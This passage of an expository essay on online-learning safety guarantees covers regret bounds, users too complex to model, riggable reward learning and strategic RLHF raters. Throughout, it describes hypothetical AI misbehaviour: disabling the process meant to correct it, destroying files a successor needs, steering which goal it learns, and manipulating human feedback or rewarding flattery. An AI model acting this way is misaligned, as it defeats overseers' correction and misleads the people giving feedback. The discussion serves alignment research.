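This is a good answer for tests whose findings are easy to check, because one successful search is then enough to reject a model. It doesn't help with a system already acting in the world, where a single failure may cause the harm. The critic also asked what happens if the remaining regret is incurred after deployment, when people may be too slow to correct a much faster system. Christiano accepted that further training could be necessary, as for any machine learning system, and hoped to break the human part down into very simple questions or eliminate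 it.

Further training can't repair every failure, because a model might disable the process that was supposed to correct it. Christiano therefore treats catastrophic failure as a separate problem. He proposes training models to stay well away from irreversible harm and searching for inputs that would make them cause it. The online guarantee covers ordinary errors.

Another participant doubted that this division covers enough. Average performance adds up separate decisions, but one wrong character can crash a program, and many small errors in the same direction can ruin a large project. Christiano suggested judging each decision by its marginal effect on the whole, but this leaves much of the difficulty to the overseer, who would need to know, for example, that a first mistake is serious even if a second one makes it irrelevant.

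### Users too complex to model

Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection, to a proposed guarantee that measures regret by the user's own beliefs and preferences. Such a bound assumes that at least one of the AI's hypotheses describes the user accurately. If the user is too complex for any of them to describe, the bound guarantees nothing. The AI may still have partial models good enough to act on, so it could do great damage without being able to recognize that it shouldn't.

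The coactive theorem still holds for a user whose preferences no set of weights describes, but only because the slack term accounts for the mismatch. In both cases, the guarantee is weakest for the users whose preferences the system models least accurately.

Kosoy therefore proposed a second requirement, which should hold even when the user is too complex to model. It compares a history in which the assistant is in charge until some future event, such as the day a company replaces it with a better system, with one in which a safe default policy is in charge until then. In both, the best possible policy takes over afterward. The assistant passes if the first history is no worse than the second. The test includes the takeover because an assistant might otherwise pass by doing well every day while destroying files that its successor would need.

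It is unclear whether any system could meet this requirement. An AI can check how well it predicts a user's answers by sampling questions, and use the default when its predictions are poor. This works less well if a user's real opinion emerges only through debate, because no sample of questions can rule out an argument that would change the user's mind.

### Learners that influence the feedback

So far the user's preferences have stayed fixed, but a system can also change them. Suppose months of topical articles lead the news site's reader to care only about topicality. A site that always presents article A then has no regret under the reader's new weights but keeps accumulating regret under the old ones. Regret alone does not determine which weights should count.

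People who give feedback can be easy to influence. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video of an agent's behavior significantly shifted the preferences people then expressed. Such a video can make feedback more accurate if it shows what the agent really does, but it could mislead people if it left out the agent's failures.

A learner that plans ahead may have a reason to exert such influence. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as a goal. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because banking is easier to do well in. Asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1.

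| | Value if the goal is banking | Value if the goal is medicine | Goal the child adopts | Value the child gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever goal is right. A child who maximizes the value of the goal it ends up with still asks the mother, because that gives it the easier goal.

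Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change the goal it expects to learn. (Armstrong earlier called such processes "biased", a sense unrelated to errors in feedback.) They prove that for every riggable process, some relabeling of the goals leads the learner to a choice that is certain to be worse by every goal it might learn.

They also simulated the example on a small grid, where the learner could choose not to ask. The learner knew that both parents would say doctor, but it treated both goals as equally likely until it asked. It pursued the money without asking, for an apparent value of 4.9. The result was worth −0.1 under the goal either parent would have given, when 0.9 was available.

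Some manipulation is still possible when the expected goal stays fixed. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can swap the goals, so that it aims for a black win if it plays white and a white win if it plays black. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is not riggable in the technical sense, but after the swap the program only has to lose, which is much easier.

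The stronger condition requires feedback only to reveal a goal that facts outside the learner's control have already settled. One way to meet it is to define the goal as what the user would have written down if nobody had switched the system on. The learner can still persuade the user to write something else, but that no longer changes its goal. Somebody then has to specify in advance what counts as the user's answer, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process that lets people revise the goal along the way will almost certainly be riggable.

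The preference perceptron is less exposed to this problem because it presents the best option under its current weights, without considering how that will affect later corrections. A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post about the same argument, proposed this kind of short-sightedness as a remedy. The reply was that the current estimate already depends on the learner's past actions. A short-sighted learner can still change the reader's tastes, even though it has no reason to plan to.

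### Raters who answer strategically

Raters can also shape their answers to control what the system learns. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) study raters who report how likely one response is to be better than another. Each rater wants as much weight as possible in the combined judgment over the whole run.

Simple averaging leads to regret of order T because the most accurate rater never gains more weight than the others. Taking the median also leads to regret of order T. If raters gain influence only by supplying the median answer, they may all settle on the same arbitrary number.

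In their mechanism, the system later learns which response was really better. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − η × (the rater's average squared error),

where η is a step size. This makes honesty the best policy for a rater who wants weight. Someone who believes a response has a 70% chance of being better has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%. With five raters, 100 rounds and the recommended step size of 0.12, an honest rater with these beliefs ends up with about three times the weight of one who always exaggerates.

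Regret here is the squared error of the combined judgment minus that of the best single rater in hindsight, and it is at most of order √T. As with other benchmarks based on people's own choices, this guarantee is only as good as the best rater. The mechanism also depends on a trustworthy final answer. If that answer comes from customers who prefer flattery, the raters who best predict what flatters them will get the weight.

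Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the idea to questions whose answers can later be checked, such as using pavement sensors to check whether a road was congested. They prove that a common method of estimating raters' reliability without such checks can have regret of order T. Their mechanism keeps the √T rate even when only one rater responds per round, and tolerates limited errors in the checks.

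Honesty is optimal in these models because raters care only about their total weight. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers raters who want the trained system to reflect their own beliefs and goals, which gives them a reason to lie. Suppose such a rater answers 50 questions per round but cares about only one. They report 0% on that question when they believe 70%, and they answer the other 49 honestly. Their average squared error rises only from 0.21 to about 0.22, so after 100 rounds they still have 89% of the weight they would have had if they had answered every question honestly.
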